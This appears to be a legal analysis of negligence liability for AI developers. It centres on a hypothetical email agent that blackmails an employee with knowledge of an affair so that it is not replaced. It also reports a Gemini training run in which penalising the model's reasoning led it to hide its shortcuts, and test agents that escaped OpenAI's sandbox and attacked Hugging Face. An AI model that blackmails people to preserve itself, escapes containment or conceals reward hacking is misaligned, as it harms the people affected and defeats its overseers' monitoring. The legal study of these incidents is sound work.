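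The judge applies these factors to a whole category of conduct. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a Ralphs truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a pickup ran into his trailer. Ralphs wanted the court to rule that it owed other motorists no duty in that situation. The California Supreme Court refused and left the details of the stop to the jury. A judge in the email-agent case would therefore ask whether releasing agents that have made threats in testing is likely enough to lead to threats against real people, and the answer is almost certainly yes. The judge would not ask whether the developer could foresee a threat about this particular employee's affair.

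A foreseeable harm can still fall outside the duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the same court accepted that workers could foreseeably carry COVID-19 home, but held that employers owed no duty of care to workers' households because the burden on employers and the community would have been too great. The email agent's developer could similarly argue that a duty to everyone its agents write to would be too burdensome. The memo weakens that argument, since moral blame counts for more when the defendant knew of a danger and controlled it. If the memo also recorded an inexpensive fix, the burden would look lighter too.

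The employee's larger problem is still the type of harm, which is distress and lost income. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes extending the duty to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Blackmail fits that description well, but the proposal would change the law, and a court could reject it no matter how foreseeable the threat was.

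### Breach and proximate cause, which the jury decides

In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, explains that the judge usually decides what the duty is and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. The jury normally decides proximate cause too. A judge decides breach or proximate cause only if reasonable jurors could not disagree.

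To decide breach, jurors consider the risk a reasonable developer would have seen at the time, not the exact injury that followed. Abungu borrows an example from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same range of risks.

Harm doesn't have to be probable to be foreseeable. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth whose door had jammed. The California Supreme Court let his claim go forward, saying that foreseeability covers whatever is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a thoughtful person to take into account. A developer that has already seen its agent blackmail somebody is in roughly the same position as the defendants in *Bigbee*, because a car had hit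 an earlier booth at the same spot.

The conduct on trial is the release of the model, so the likelihood of harm must be counted across everyone who might encounter it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each firm's agent had a one-in-a-million chance of threatening someone on any given day. If 100,000 firms used it, the developer should expect about 36 threats a year. A developer therefore cannot rely on the problem being rare for any one customer.

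Section 29 of the Third Restatement, which addresses proximate cause, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Its best-known illustration is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If the child drops the gun on her toe and breaks it, the hunter is not liable, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that she might shoot someone.

The employee's claim easily passes this test. If the developer was careless to release the agent, that was because the agent might threaten people, and it threatened the employee. The result would be less clear if the developer had known only that its agent sometimes deleted files without permission. The developer could then argue that the risk it took was file deletion and did not include blackmail. The employee's lawyer would reply that both are unauthorized actions an agent takes in pursuit of a goal.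 The outcome would depend on how broadly the court describes the risk.

### How broadly should courts describe the harm?

Almost any accident can count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how specifically it is described. Every developer would lose on foreseeability if the harm were described as "an AI agent harmed someone," but most would avoid liability if it were described as "an email agent used an affair to stop a software replacement."

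Much like Choi, Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. He applies this mainly to businesses that deploy AI, reasoning that current systems do limited jobs and fail in recognizable ways, such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. He allows that more general future systems might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable.

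The email agent falls between these cases. Its job is narrow, but blackmail is not an obvious way to do that job badly. A developer with no test results could therefore use Herbosch's exception in its defence, but one that has recorded blackmail in testing cannot, because it knows the category from experience.

Weil also favours a broad description, but at the proximate cause stage. Abungu reports that Weil considers some AI failures fairly predictable, but complex alignment failures, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend, much less so. Weil would have courts hold the developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Weil would prefer strict liability for the most dangerous systems and treats this approach as a fallback. A summary of Weil's longer article, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, lists the need to prove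 negligence among the main shortcomings of current law.

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) is much more pessimistic. It examines tools that advise people such as doctors and investors. These tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, so their users often cannot tell an error from an insight. Selbst argues that if errors are usually unforeseeable, negligence law stops working, and legislators may need to require interpretable systems. This is a serious worry for a tool that recommends a drug, but it applies less to the email agent's developer, because anyone who reads a blackmail email can see that something has gone wrong.

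Abungu offers a reason for resolving doubts in the victim's favour. Engineers specify a system's inputs and intended outputs, and leave other things unspecified. Developers of language models chose an architecture that is accurate but hard to interpret, and training methods that set a goal without specifying how the model should reach it. On this account, the models are opaque and unpredictable because of decisions that developers made for the sake of performance. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers use that opacity and unpredictability as a defence.

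Abungu would therefore change the law only at the duty stage. Courts would treat any personal injury as foreseeable if a developer's autonomous agent caused it through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. These three causes closely match the kinds of AI risk that Lior (2024) distinguishes in *Holding AI Accountable*. Breach and proximate cause would stay as they are, because juries already look at the facts at those stages without requiring that the exact injury be foreseeable. Abungu thinks plaintiffs lose too early at the duty stage. Kentucky moved to a more categorical approach in 2013 largely because its judges had been ending too many cases before trial.

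The premise that developers chose opacity is weaker than it looks, because decision trees and shallow neural networks, which Abungu lists among the transparent alternatives, can't do what a modern email agent does. The developer had to choose between an opaque language model and no language model. That supports holding it responsible for the risks of selling one, but it doesn't show that a more careful developer could have sold a transparent one. Abungu also dismisses companies' spending on interpretability as a late and secondary effort. That view is harder to apply to the email agent's developer, which examined the model's internals and found part of the cause, so the argument from opacity is stronger against a developer that never looked.

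Abungu anticipates the objection that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that a broader duty might encourage general precautions such as more transparent designs.

The proposal covers only negligence, not product liability, and it excludes purely economic loss. Abungu's examples involve physical harm: a patient who dies after a hospital's agent postpones surgery, and a resident burned when an agent turns on a stove. But the article counts mental well-being as part of personal injury, so the employee's distress might qualify, while the lost wages would not. The reform would change little in California, because *Cabral* already requires judges there to think in categories, but it would matter more in New York.

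A harder objection is that different judges may describe the same accident differently. Abungu, citing van der Merwe and colleagues, accepts that one court might readily find a harm foreseeable while another treats it as an outlier. A fixed category at the duty stage would reduce this variation there, but lawyers could still argue about the description before the jury. Good records limit the problem more effectively. For example, the email agent's developer had watched its agent threaten to expose an affair to avoid replacement, so the threat to the employee was foreseeable even if described very narrowly.

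### Are the behavioural tests enough on their own?

If the tests already make blackmail foreseeable, discovering an internal state may add very little. Duty requires only a foreseeable category of harm, and section 29 requires only that the harm match the risk. A tester who knows nothing about a model's internal activity can establish both by recording that the agent blackmailed someone.

Experience with lawyers who filed invented cases supports the same conclusion. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, report that lawyers in the early cases told judges they hadn't known AI could make up a precedent. Since 2024, ethics guidance from the American Bar Association and several states has made that excuse much harder to believe. To have that effect, the guidance only had to tell lawyers that models invent cases, without explaining how.

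The developer's best argument is that it designed its tests to provoke blackmail, so they reveal little about what the agent would do in an ordinary office. A carmaker could not defend itself by pointing out that the wall in its crash test was artificial. But carmakers know roughly how often cars hit things, whereas nobody knows how often an email agent meets conditions like those in the test. Behavioural tests therefore prove that the harm was possible, but the parties can still dispute how likely it was.

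*Acting with AI* describes an incident outside the laboratory in February 2026, in which a software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had not reviewed the post. This was retaliation rather than blackmail, but it makes it harder for developers to claim that agents act against people only in staged tests.

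### What the mechanism adds

A developer who knows why a system fails may be able to predict when it will fail. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* gives the example of an image classifier that scored highly at recognizing wolves. Researchers found that it was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs in its training data had snowy backgrounds. Anyone who knew this could predict that the classifier would miss a wolf on grass, which its high scores alone gave no reason to expect.

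The email agent's memo similarly records a routine trigger for the internal state, news of a replacement, so the developer can no longer say that the tests involved only unusual conditions.

Knowing the mechanism may also make harm foreseeable in situations that nobody tested. Suppose the agent had threatened a supplier after repeatedly failing to get an invoice corrected. The staged tests involved replacement, so the developer could call this an unexpected chain of events. That argument would be much weaker if the memo showed that the same state also rises after repeated failure. The published evidence supports only a cautious version of this point, since different emotions increased different kinds of misconduct in different Claude models. Neither a developer nor a jury should assume that a mechanism found in one setting works the same way in another.

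Restrepo and colleagues make the strongest claim that knowing a mechanism makes harm foreseeable. They argue that invented legal precedents are a foreseeable engineering risk because one can calculate the step at which a model switches from sound text to fabrication. If they are right, a defendant could no longer call such a failure an inexplicable accident.

Their evidence is a deliberately simplified model of attention, the operation by which a language model weighs earlier text when it chooses what comes next. Each type of content is a short list of numbers, or vector: facts (0.4, −0.3), correct law (0.8, 0), a hard legal question (−0.2, −0.2) and fabrication (0.9, 0.5). At each step, the simplified model takes a weighted average of the vectors so far and produces the type whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. They simulated the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a case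 in which lawyers filed six opinions that did not exist. The model repeated two facts, gave six correct statements of law and then fabricated a case.

By the paper's own numbers, the run of correct statements eventually causes the model to fabricate, and the hard question delays this, although the paper attributes the pull towards fabrication to the hard question. Fabrication beats correct law when the attention-weighted average has a positive dot product with the fabrication vector minus the correct-law vector, (0.1, 0.5). Per unit of attention, a correct statement adds 0.08 to that dot product, a fact subtracts 0.11 and the hard question subtracts 0.12. A mechanism helps someone to foresee harm only if it identifies the right trigger, and a lawyer who trusted the paper's explanation would be most suspicious of the hard question instead of the run of correct statements.

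Showing that a harm was calculable also does not show that it was foreseeable. The weather follows physical laws, but a farmer is not negligent for failing to predict next month's hail. Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person could have found out about the actual system before the harm. On this point the email agent's developer is in a worse position than the lawyers in *Mata*, because its researchers experimented on the model itself and recorded their findings. Restrepo and colleagues concede that courts were able to sanction the lawyers without any theory of tipping points.

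The memo can show that the developer had been alerted to a danger even if experts still disagree about what the internal state represents, just as a report of smoke can alert a landlord before anyone has found the fire. Some lawyers will object that the science is too immature for court, and *Acting with AI* says that interpretability "cannot bear the evidentiary weight" of tort cases. That is a fair warning for a plaintiff who wants to prove what happened inside the agent on the day of the threat, but proving foreseeability requires less conclusive evidence.

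An interpretability finding would matter most if behavioural tests had revealed no harmful behaviour. If an agent never blackmailed anyone in testing, but its internal activity showed that it had recognized the scenarios as tests, the developer would have a specific reason to distrust the results. This would not prove that the agent would misbehave elsewhere, but it would greatly weaken the defence that careful testing had revealed no danger. A finding that the agent blackmails people only under strong artificial steering would be much weaker evidence that the harm was foreseeable, because behaviour that researchers can induce this way is not necessarily likely when a customer uses the model.

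In the email-agent case the harm was foreseeable without the finding. The table sets out what each further level of knowledge would change.

| Stage | Developer knows the behaviour | It also knows the mechanism | It also knows a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty (judge) | Threats by agents are a foreseeable category of harm. | The developer's conduct looks more blameworthy. | The burden of a duty looks lighter. |
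| Breach (jury) | Threats were foreseeable, but the developer can dispute how likely they were outside tests. | That dispute is harder to win, because an ordinary event raises the state. | The harm is no more foreseeable, but releasing the agent without the remedy is harder to excuse. |
| Proximate cause (jury) | The employee suffered the kind of harm that the tests recorded. | Threats in untested situations may also fall within the risk. | Nothing changes. |

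Herbosch thinks the standard should become stricter as a developer learns more about its agent and the agent's limitations. This is his view of what the law ought to do, but ordinary breach analysis already tends toward the same result.

### Early versions, separate teams and rival laboratories

The developer may say that its memo describes an early version of the model that it never released. American courts generally allow evidence of earlier incidents to prove notice if they were similar enough to alert the defendant, and they demand less similarity for this purpose than for proving a defect. An early version of the same model would probably qualify. (California's Gilead litigation, about a safer drug that was still in development, raises a different question about early-stage knowledge.)

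The developer's next steps matter more. If it tested the final version thoroughly and the blackmail had almost disappeared, it could reasonably have thought the risk small, though not zero. If it did not repeat the tests, it has no basis for saying that the problem had gone away. Findings about a mechanism carry over to the final version less reliably than findings about behaviour, because later training can change what an internal state does. Findings about a remedy need retesting for the same reason.

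Large developers also divide the work, so a testing team might know about the blackmail, an interpretability team about the internal state and a training team about a possible remedy, while the managers who approve the release know none of it. The company usually cannot use these divisions to deny that it knew. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats an employer as knowing whatever its employee knows and ought, using ordinary care, to pass on. Researchers whose job is to find risks before release plainly ought to pass on a finding like this one. Whether an intern ought to report a finding from an unfinished side project is less clear, and outside academics who study a model are usually not the company's legal agents.

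The case is harder when nobody at the company knows all the relevant facts. One team might know that a certain state increases blackmail, and another that news of a replacement raises the same state. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew to decide whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. That was a criminal case, and other courts have been reluctant to establish a guilty mind this way. An employee suing the developer does not need to combine the teams' knowledge, because negligence also covers what the company should have known. The employee can argue that a reasonable developer would have made sure the two teams shared their findings.

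A rival's discovery can make a harm foreseeable only if the developer could reasonably have learned of it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their field and keep up with scientific discoveries. By that standard, other developers should have known about Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon after it appeared in April 2026. They are not expected to know what a competitor keeps secret. If a researcher who knows the secret changes jobs but still owes the old employer confidentiality, agency law generally does not treat the new employer as knowing it.

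Even a published finding gives a rival developer only partial knowledge of the risk in its own model. Outsiders have recorded blackmail in Google's Gemma models as well as in Claude, so a rival can hardly deny that language models sometimes do this in tests. It can more plausibly deny knowing that a particular state causes blackmail in its own model, since the attempts to repeat Anthropic's steering results have been small or inconclusive. It can also plausibly deny knowing that a remedy that worked on another developer's model would work on its own. Choi's point that reasonable developers need not adopt frontier techniques helps the rival only to a limited extent, because reading a competitor's paper takes much less work than building a set of probes, and the paper may be enough to show that the rival should have run some ordinary behavioural tests.

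Rane observes that the companies best able to foresee harmful behaviour currently have little incentive to look for it. Constructive knowledge only partly corrects this, because a developer that avoids frontier research can still argue that reasonable inquiry did not require it.

### Hindsight

Jurors read the memo after the agent has threatened someone, when the threat looks inevitable, but they must judge the developer by what it knew or should have known when it released the model. In the AXRP interview, Weil says that the way a system failed can reveal something about what its developers knew or should have known, but warns against reading too much into it, because they did not know that the system would fail in that particular way.

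A memo written before the release partly protects against hindsight bias, since nobody can say that the plaintiff's experts invented the danger afterwards. But a developer with a research programme like Anthropic's would have a long list of possible warnings on the day of release. At trial, the plaintiff's lawyer will pick out the one that came true, and it will look far more prominent than it did at the time.

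Knowing the mechanism makes hindsight bias worse because jurors can link the events into a story in which the agent read about its replacement, the internal state rose, and the threat followed. But the unsteered model in Anthropic's scenarios usually did not blackmail anyone, even though the scenarios gave it strong reasons to. Jurors should see the memo alongside the developer's own figure for how often the unsteered model resorted to blackmail. They should also see the rest of the file as it stood on the release date, including warnings about harms that never occurred and any warnings the developer's staff had marked as urgent.

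## What does reasonable care require after the discovery?

Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a developer liable for it. Carmakers foresee that people will die in their cars, but that alone does not make them negligent. Jurors in the email-agent case would decide whether the developer responded to its discovery as a reasonably careful company would have. They would look at who read the memo and what those people did about it, before the release and while customers were using the agent.

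### How knowledge raises the care expected

A developer is held at least to the standard of competent people in its field, and knowing more than they do can raise that standard. Under Section 289 of the Second Restatement, people are held to what a reasonable person would know, plus any superior knowledge they actually have. Section 12 of the Third Restatement treats above-average skill or knowledge as a circumstance jurors should consider.

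In *Cervelli v. Graves* (1983), a professional driver with long experience collided with a pickup on an icy road. The jury cleared him after the judge said the law did not demand exceptional skill or caution. The Wyoming Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jurors should have been free to consider how a reasonable person with his experience would have driven. *Hill v. Sparks* (1976), from Missouri, is closer to the case of the email agent because it depended on what the defendant knew. The operator of an earth-moving machine let his sister ride on its ladder, although he had reason to know the danger, and she fell to her death. The appeals court held that the jury could judge him by what he knew.

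Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous agents, and a jury could find only one of them careless. A rival that never looked inside its model has to do what Choi's reasonably prudent modeller would do, which would probably include ordinary behavioural tests. The email agent's developer has to do that and also act sensibly on its memo. The developer does not have to do the impossible, and the memo records no remedy, but the developer can still use the memo's finding that news of a replacement triggers the state.

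*Operational Agency* proposes that courts treat the safeguards built into a system as evidence of how much care its makers took. Under this proposal, if the email agent's developer could read the internal state but shipped the agent without a safeguard that did so, courts would count that against the developer.

### What the developer could have done

The easiest precaution is to report the discovery to the people who decide on the release. It takes a meeting, and the developer gains nothing by skipping it, because California law usually treats a company as knowing what its researchers know.

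Further investigation requires more resources. The researchers could check whether the state still makes blackmail more likely in the final version of the model, and whether other ordinary events trigger that state. But a developer that waited until it understood its model completely would never release one. Reasonable care more plausibly requires enough work to answer the questions on which the release depends.

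The developer could also delay or limit the release. Ramakrishnan points out that Anthropic held back a powerful model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and ended the pause on 1 October. These examples make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody in the industry can wait, although neither proves that the law required it. For the email agent, the developer could also set narrower limits, such as letting it draft replies but requiring a person to send them, or blocking it from reading mail about its own replacement.

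Running probes during deployment is harder to assess, because it is not yet an established practice. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. A plaintiff would respond by citing *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast, and neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device.

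Radios were cheap, though, and everyone knew they worked. The published probes are less proven, and the one in the small Gemma study gave only a late and unreliable signal. A developer whose own tests showed that its probe worked much better would have far less excuse for leaving it out.

After release, the developer can still retrain the model or withdraw it. California's standard jury instructions include a claim for negligently failing to recall or retrofit a product when a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change or switch off every copy at once, without having to find owners as a carmaker does in a recall. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot get them back, so it has to take more of its precautions before release.

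### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the *T.J. Hooper* opinion, gave lawyers a way to compare precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous day. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save it. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

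*B* < *P* × *L*.

The sensible way to apply this is to compare each precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent, since few precautions prevent all of the loss. Suppose the email agent's developer could run a monitor that stops 60% of coercive acts and costs $600,000 a year. All the figures are invented. A session is one run of the agent through a task.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
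|---|---|---|
| Sessions a year | 50 million | 5 million |
| Coercive acts, at one per million sessions | 50 | 5 |
| Expected loss, at an average of $40,000 each | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss the monitor would prevent | $1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the monitor | $600,000 | $600,000 |

The large developer is careless if it does without the monitor, because it would save $600,000 while allowing $1.2 million in harm to other people. The small developer is not careless if it does the same, because the monitor would cost five times as much as the harm it prevented. The monitor's cost equals the harm it prevents at 25 million sessions.

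The small developer's result depends on the monitor costing the same at any scale. If the cost is mostly computing time, at 1.2 cents a session, the small developer would pay $60,000 to prevent $120,000 of harm, and it too would be careless not to use the monitor. A court would need to know how much of the cost is fixed.

The burden also includes the monitor's false alarms. If it wrongly stopped one session in a thousand, the large developer's customers would face 50,000 false alarms a year, compared with 30 real threats stopped. At $5 of staff time each, those alarms would add $250,000 to the cost, and the monitor would still be worth having. A rate of one in 200 would add $1.25 million, enough that the monitor would no longer be worth having. False alarms are a real concern for a probe that also reacts to customers' desperate emails.

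Withdrawing the agent is much harder to justify on these figures. Each session carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $40,000 harm, or an expected harm of four cents. If a session is worth 50 cents to the customer, withdrawal would cost customers far more than the harm it prevented. That would change if the agent coerced someone more than 12.5 times per million sessions and the developer had no cheaper way to stop it.

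Because the formula uses the average loss of $40,000, it gives the same result whether 50 victims lose $40,000 each or 49 lose $20,000 each and one loses just over a million. California's standard jury instruction on reasonable care contains no formula; jurors are to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The arithmetic is more useful to the lawyers and experts who argue about whether a precaution was worth its cost.

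### Which terms does an interpretability finding change?

The finding changes what the developer knows about *P*, but not how often the agent threatens people. If news of a replacement triggers the state, the risk is concentrated in sessions where such news comes up, and the developer can aim its precautions at them. Suppose that is 2% of sessions. A monitor confined to those would check one million sessions instead of 50 million. At a rate of one false alarm per thousand sessions, it would raise 1,000 false alarms instead of 50,000. But it would miss every threat with another trigger.

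The finding can also lower *B*. Money a developer has already spent on research doesn't count as a cost of installing the monitor, because it can't be recovered either way. If the small developer had already spent $500,000 of its $600,000 on building and testing the probe, installing the monitor would cost another $100,000 and prevent $120,000 of harm. A rival of the same size that had done no research would still face the full $600,000. The superior-knowledge rule therefore makes some economic sense, since precautions are often cheaper for the company that already understands the problem.

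*L* stays about the same, because the model's internal state doesn't change how much the victim suffers. The finding also doesn't establish the 60% figure. Steering experiments can show that a state contributes to blackmail without showing how many threats a monitor would catch in time. The developer would have to measure that separately, on mail similar to its customers'.

### Why the laboratory rate is not the field rate

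The number in the memo, which was 22% in Anthropic's blackmail tests, is far too high to use for *P*. Applied to 50 million sessions, it would mean 11 million blackmail attempts a year and a loss of $440 billion.

The 22% is the rate of blackmail when the model faces all the pressures that the researchers built into the scenario. The field rate is that figure multiplied by the share of real sessions that present something similar, assuming the agent behaves as it did in the test. If that share were one in 220,000, the field rate would be the one per million in the table. If it were one in 22,000, the small developer would be careless to go without the monitor even at the full $600,000. The test doesn't measure this share, because the researchers created the pressures themselves. Blackmail rates from steered models are even further from the field rate.

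The developer can estimate the field rate by monitoring ordinary use, if its customers agree. By a standard statistical rule, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After a million sessions without a threat, the rate could still be three per million, which for the large developer would mean 150 threats and $6 million of harm a year. Ruling out a rate above one per million takes about three million sessions without a threat. The large developer would reach that number in about three weeks and the small one in about seven months. The result holds only if the reviewers can recognise the agent's threats.

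A limited first release with close monitoring can be a reasonable response to the memo, because it exposes fewer people while the developer finds out what *P* is. Releasing the agent to everyone without collecting data would be harder to defend, because the developer could not later rely on a low field rate that it had never tried to measure.

### Why Ramakrishnan defends negligence

This weighing would matter less under strict liability, where the developer would pay for the harm whether or not the monitor was worth its cost. Ramakrishnan notes that legal scholars have mostly thought negligence unsuited to AI, but defends it, with qualifications, as the main doctrine for frontier models. Negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to their developers under existing law.

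The duty to take reasonable care applies even when no one sells the model. A frontier model can still harm people when a developer uses it internally, fails to prevent its theft or gives away its weights. Product liability covers few of these situations because it generally depends on a commercial sale.

The other main reason is that a frontier model may help many people who never pay its developer. If the developer had to pay for all the harm the model caused but could not charge for all its benefits, it might withhold useful functions. Under negligence, courts can count those lost benefits as part of the burden of a precaution.

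In the invented example, the large developer's agent would still coerce 20 people a year with the monitor running, at a total loss of $800,000. Those people would recover nothing under negligence, because the developer had taken reasonable care, but it would have to pay them under strict liability. The developer would install the monitor under either rule, because the monitor costs $600,000 and prevents $1.2 million in losses. The rules differ in who bears the remaining $800,000, and having to pay it might lead the developer to offer less of the product.

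Ramakrishnan largely sets aside fairness between the victim and the developer, while accepting that it is central to tort law. One justification is that fairness in individual cases may matter little compared with risks as large as a biological catastrophe. This is persuasive for bioweapons but not for the email agent, whose few, identifiable victims got nothing from the product. A better justification in that case is Ramakrishnan's argument that neither tort law nor ordinary morality settles when fairness requires strict liability.

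Ramakrishnan concedes that plaintiffs may find it hard, or at least expensive, to prove carelessness, and proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine as a remedy. If a model did something clearly flawed, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without other evidence that the developer had been careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, that violates society's clear safety expectations, or that departs from the developer's own specific intentions.

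Blackmail would almost certainly qualify under any of these. The doctrine would help the email agent's victim less than it would help the victim of a rival company that had written no memo, because the memo is already evidence of carelessness. The doctrine could therefore partly offset the advantage a company gains by not looking. The Article proposes it as a change to the law, and courts have not yet taken it up.

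### When a repair hides the warning sign

A developer that tries to fix its model must also do so carefully. If a garage responds to a flashing oil light by removing the bulb, the driver sees fewer warnings, but the car is more dangerous than before.

Google described a comparable accident in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to its written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run only by what the model wrote would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

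The same thing could happen with a probe. If the email agent's developer trained the model to keep its desperation reading low, the model might make fewer threats, or it might make threats without the activity the probe detects. Anthropic has raised a similar concern, warning that training away emotional expression could teach a model to mask the underlying patterns. Google's episode is not direct evidence about internal states, because it concerned written reasoning.

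A repair can reduce misbehaviour and still leave more victims. Suppose the large developer's agents commit 50 coercive acts a year, of which the monitor stops 30 and misses 20. If retraining halved the number of acts to 25 but made them harder to detect, the monitor might catch only 10% of them, stopping two or three a year and missing about 22. The developer's dashboard would still show a fall of more than 90% in confirmed threats, because it counts only the acts the monitor catches.

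A careful developer would therefore keep at least one measure that it did not use in training, such as a separate probe or a new set of staged tests in which people read what the agent did. It would also check for other kinds of harm, since steering towards calm states made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview more destructive. A jury might forgive a developer that made Google's mistake before anyone had described it, but it would be much harder for a developer to argue that it acted reasonably if it deliberately repeated the mistake after October 2026 and then relied on the lower reading as proof of safety.

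### California v. OpenAI

The current case most relevant to these ideas involves experimental models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on these models escaped OpenAI's testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets and had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

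California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete a task. It alleges that OpenAI nevertheless removed safeguards from the models during testing, then "ignored or missed" signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

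The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the incidents before July resembled the July attack, they would be strong evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger. But the total alone does not show how many happened before July or how serious they were, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide details.

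None of these allegations depends on an internal state. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, California alleges that OpenAI knew about behaviour, the shallowest of the three levels of knowledge. If the state wins on that basis, a plaintiff with something like the email agent's memo would have stronger evidence of knowledge than California did. If the state loses, a finding that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable would be more useful to other developers than a finding that it did not know enough, because the latter would leave room for a plaintiff with better evidence of knowledge.

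California has not sued for negligence. It relies on two other claims:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. California's case includes allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own safety policies.
- A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

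What a defendant knew can decide a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. OpenAI could reply that it never promoted its agents' escape and was trying to contain them.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants. They could be far larger if it counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking monetary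 damages, but the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for them, so someone in the position of the email agent's victim would need a separate claim to recover damages.

Barmann reports that at a press conference Bonta compared AI to a car or a toy and said, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That is close to the standard of reasonable care, and the dispute would be over which safeguards are "proper". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. He added that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

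That last point could backfire as a legal defence. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly call it unforeseeable, and under *The T.J. Hooper* it cannot rely on industry practice alone. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it showed that other careful laboratories had tested similar models with similar safeguards, and that better safeguards would have cost too much or failed anyway.

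By late August, OpenAI had said it was building more isolated testing environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using such later precautions to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to take them. Courts can admit evidence of them for other purposes, such as answering a claim that they were not feasible.

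### Other suits over what developers knew

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) had already sued OpenAI over the same attack in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. LASST also invokes section 1714.46 of the Civil Code to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

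The word "knowingly" may be LASST's main obstacle. Even with section 1714.46, LASST must prove what OpenAI itself knew. Knowing that an agent might break into a computer is different from knowing that it is doing so. Evidence of a known risk, such as the email agent's memo, supports a negligence claim much better than a claim under a statute that requires knowing access.

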